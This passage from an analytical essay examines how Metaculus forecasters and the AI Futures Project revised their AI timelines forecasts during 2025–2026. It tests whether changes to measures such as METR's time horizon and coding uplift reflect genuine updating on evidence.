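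Then both dates moved earlier. On 4 September 2026, just after Astra's launch, a commenter on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog noted that the median for general AI was still February 2033. By 26 October the Metaculus median was November 2030, more than two years earlier. The weaker question's median was September 2027, although the passage of time alone should have pushed it past the middle of 2029. Astra is the obvious explanation, but other AI news came out during the same seven weeks, and no forecaster had said in advance how much a result like Astra's would change their forecast.

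In the October copy, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The stricter question resolves to the day developers first publicly described the successful system, even if the judgement comes later. If the weaker question works the same way, the crowd gave at least a 25% chance that an existing system, perhaps Astra, already qualifies and nobody has shown it yet. Some of that probability may also come from people who forecast before September and haven't updated their forecasts since.

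## A published timelines model that is revised as evidence arrives

Unlike the Metaculus crowd, the AI Futures Project, a research group, publishes a model that shows in advance how far new evidence should move its forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues enter near-term measurements of AI, and the model calculates a date for fully automated programming. Anyone can enter a different measurement and see the new date.

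The case therefore contains a published rule, a series of measurements and a series of later forecasts, which is nearly everything the test needs. But the authors have changed the rule several times as the measurements came in. They also use judgement to adjust the model's output before adopting it as their forecast, so the update the model implies only approximates their own.

### From the length of a task to a date

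The timelines model's main input was originally METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has an AI model attempt the same tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that AI models usually complete the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the success rate as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% in a stricter version. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

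The project uses the horizon to date a milestone it calls the automated coder. An AI company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait is

wait = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months and must reach three years at 80% success. The longest 80% horizon that METR had published by April was about 1.5 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, three years is 4,000 times as long, which takes 12 doublings, or 66 months. The table shows the wait under other assumptions.

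| | Three years required | One year required |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 66 months | 57 months |
| Doubling every 4 months | 48 months | 42 months |

The project's model gives earlier dates than this simple exponential. In the model, AI speeds up AI research, and each doubling of the horizon may take less time than the one before.

### Five forecasts in nineteen months

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a detailed future in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that the scenario's overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than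 the automated coder, was 2030. The project's model at the time gave December 2028, but he expected it to contain undiscovered mistakes.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
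| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (previously the end of 2028) | 2027 (previously about 2030) |

The December 2025 model put the automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Most of that shift came from changes to the modelling, which would have moved the date by years even if every measurement had stayed the same since April. In The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, Kokotajlo explained the longer timelines by saying that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Slower progress is evidence that should move a forecast, but it accounts for the smaller part of the change.

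A study that treated the measurements as cruxes would find a very large but meaningless update ratio for these months, because the authors had changed their minds about how AI progress works, which no crux question covered.

### What moved the date in April 2026

Four months later the dates moved back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons why Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved about 18 months earlier:

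- METR had released a new version of its tests, and the horizon was growing faster on it than on the old one.
- New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend that began in 2024.
- Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of the first two reasons and partly after further analysis of the older data.
- He had cut the required horizon from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

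The first reason is partly a change of measuring instrument, the second is clearly evidence, and the fourth changes the rule that connects the measurement to the forecast. The authors also mention the rapid growth of coding products and the continued optimism of researchers at AI companies, but they don't say how many months each reason shifted the forecast.

The fourth reason accounts for roughly six months, or a third of the 18-month shift, if each doubling takes four months. Cutting the requirement to a third saves log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings. This estimate uses a simple exponential rather than the model's own calculation, and it probably overstates the effect. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, a one-year horizon arrives after about 27 months, which matches Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date. The cut then saves only about two months,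 because it removes the last and fastest doublings.

Lifland is a useful comparison because the post reports no change to his required horizon. He lowered his doubling time estimate from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his median also moved about 18 months earlier. His date was further away to begin with, so this shortened his expected wait by almost 30%, compared with almost 40% for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's larger cut to the doubling time probably explains some of that difference, so lowering his required horizon seems to have had a modest effect on his date.

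### Learning, or escaping the old conditional

Changing the requirement can be a legitimate response to evidence. Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to handle before a company could do without its programmers, and Kokotajlo's figure of three years was a guess about AI systems that did not exist yet. Opus 4.6 gave him some evidence about it. If a model with a horizon of about an hour already does a large share of programmers' work, full automation may require a horizon shorter than three years.

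But the same freedom lets a forecaster keep any date. Suppose the doubling time had stayed at 5.5 months, but a forecaster was attached to a wait of 48 months. In the simple calculation, they could keep that forecast by cutting the required horizon from three years to about four months. They could justify the cut by saying that the latest model was surprisingly useful, and nobody could prove them wrong.

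Kokotajlo's change doesn't fit that pattern well. He cut the requirement when the measurements already implied an earlier date, so the two changes added up. In the simple calculation, the faster doubling time alone brings the date forward by 18 months, and both changes together bring it forward by 24. He therefore moved about a third further than his old rule implied, whereas someone defending a forecast usually moves less.

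On the other hand, cutting the requirement moved him back towards the view he was famous for. He hadn't said beforehand what would change the requirement, so a suspicious reader would want to know whether he would have raised it if Opus 4.6 had been disappointing. The December revision counts in his favour, because it moved the project's dates away from the date in the title of its best-known work, and newspapers reported the change as a climbdown.

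The authors could remove most of the doubt by publishing two dates with each update, one using the old model and settings with the new measurements, and one that also includes any changes to the model and settings. The difference would show how much of the shift came from those changes. Outsiders can attempt this comparison because the project's website keeps dated copies of each author's settings and lets visitors enter their own.

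### When the indicator cannot be read

By the time Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo, METR could no longer measure such models well. To find a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

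The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the uncertainty about this one model amounts to 15 months, nearly as much as Kokotajlo's April shift. The trend relies on many models, which reduces the effect of this uncertainty, but the newest models matter most for judging whether progress has sped up.

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, the upper end of METR's measurement range. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeated METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

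A reading of "at least 16 hours" can leave a crux unresolved. Suppose one theory of AI progress predicts a horizon of 20 hours for a new model and a rival theory predicts 40. Both predict a reading of at least 16, so the reading gives a forecaster no reason to shift from one theory towards the other. If the forecaster had agreed beforehand that a horizon of 30 hours would change their mind, they would have to wait for longer tasks or choose another measure.

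METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues released the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The new tests also include work that calls for judgement, on which the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

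The horizon therefore depends on the kind of task, so "a one-year horizon" needs to specify which kind. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's earlier set. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. At four months per doubling, horizons take more than 17 months to grow by a factor of 20.

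Horizons seem to be much shorter on everyday work than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own data to put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolating from METR's tests gives horizons 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. Some of that gap was expected, because METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is also widening. If he is right, forecasters should lengthen their estimate of the required horizon, whereas Kokotajlo shortened his in April.

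### Replacing the indicator

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the time horizon a smaller role in August. They explained that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree greatly about how much the trend will speed up. Both problems had existed from the start, and they said they had been looking for alternatives.

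Their new preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the time until uplift reaches the required level is the doubling time multiplied by log2 of (required uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1). Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, so uplift would reach the required level in spring 2028. A third method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies.

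Uplift makes the endpoint of the forecast clearer, and raising the requirement from 20 to 32 would add less than four months to the wait. But the starting value is now less certain. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that probably underestimated uplift because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same formula gives a wait of more than 44 months, until 2030. The evidence for rapid growth comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and the authors think those estimates are probably too high.

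A forecaster who can choose between indicators can often find one that supports the existing forecast. The blog Second Thoughts noted that the project's own earlier scoring put uplift at only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted and the revenue of leading AI companies at 80%. The authors therefore gave the most weight to uplift, the measure furthest behind their scenario, which we would not expect if they were protecting their forecast.

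The switch also hardly changed the forecast, because all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. It would be stronger evidence if the methods had been independent, but the same people chose the settings for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards settings that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his own figures.

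The August update also changed what the authors were forecasting. Until then, they had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. From August on, the dates assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Dates from April and August may therefore be answers to slightly different questions.

### An outcome to which the model gave less than 4%

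On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on AI research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the AI Futures Project concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

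Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In the August model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. They now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.

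This is the closest the AI Futures Project has come to a complete test, because the model from before the event can be used to make a conditional forecast. The project ran the model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Kokotajlo's earlier median was the end of 2028, so the implied update was about 22 months. If we take "some point in 2027" to mean the middle of the year, he moved about 18 months, an update ratio of roughly 80%. On a logarithmic scale of the remaining wait, the ratio is nearer 58%.

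These ratios are only illustrations, because the authors worked out the conditional after reading METR's report. The ratios also depend on how the authors described the event. The predicted dates were later when they kept only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. Choosing the description afterwards therefore gives a forecaster some control over the implied update.

Moving less than the conditional forecast implied may also have been correct. A model becomes less believable when something happens that it made very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in a model that gave the event a 4% chance, and put the other 10% on a different account that gave it 40%. If the event happens, their confidence in the model should fall to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.04), or about 47%. They then have little reason to follow its conditional forecast closely. The authors looked for what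 was wrong with their model but reached no strong conclusions.

The evidence was uncertain too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the benchmark index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

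Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote about the olympiad medals, agreed with the direction of the change but thought it came late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he says that many such updates look like people "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace. His criticism is partly fair. If the forecasters could have guessed in August what METR would find, then under the averaging rule they should have updated at that point. But a company's statements about itself deserve less trust than an outside investigation, even a redacted one, so it was reasonable to hold back some of the update until METR had looked.

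We may not get a clear test of the 2027 forecast either. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive had already called for a voluntary one, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and companies have held back, the authors can say that their condition was never met. Tetlock's experts often said the same about their failed forecasts, but here the authors stated the condition beforehand. The condition would be much harder to misuse if they also said now how large a slowdown would count.
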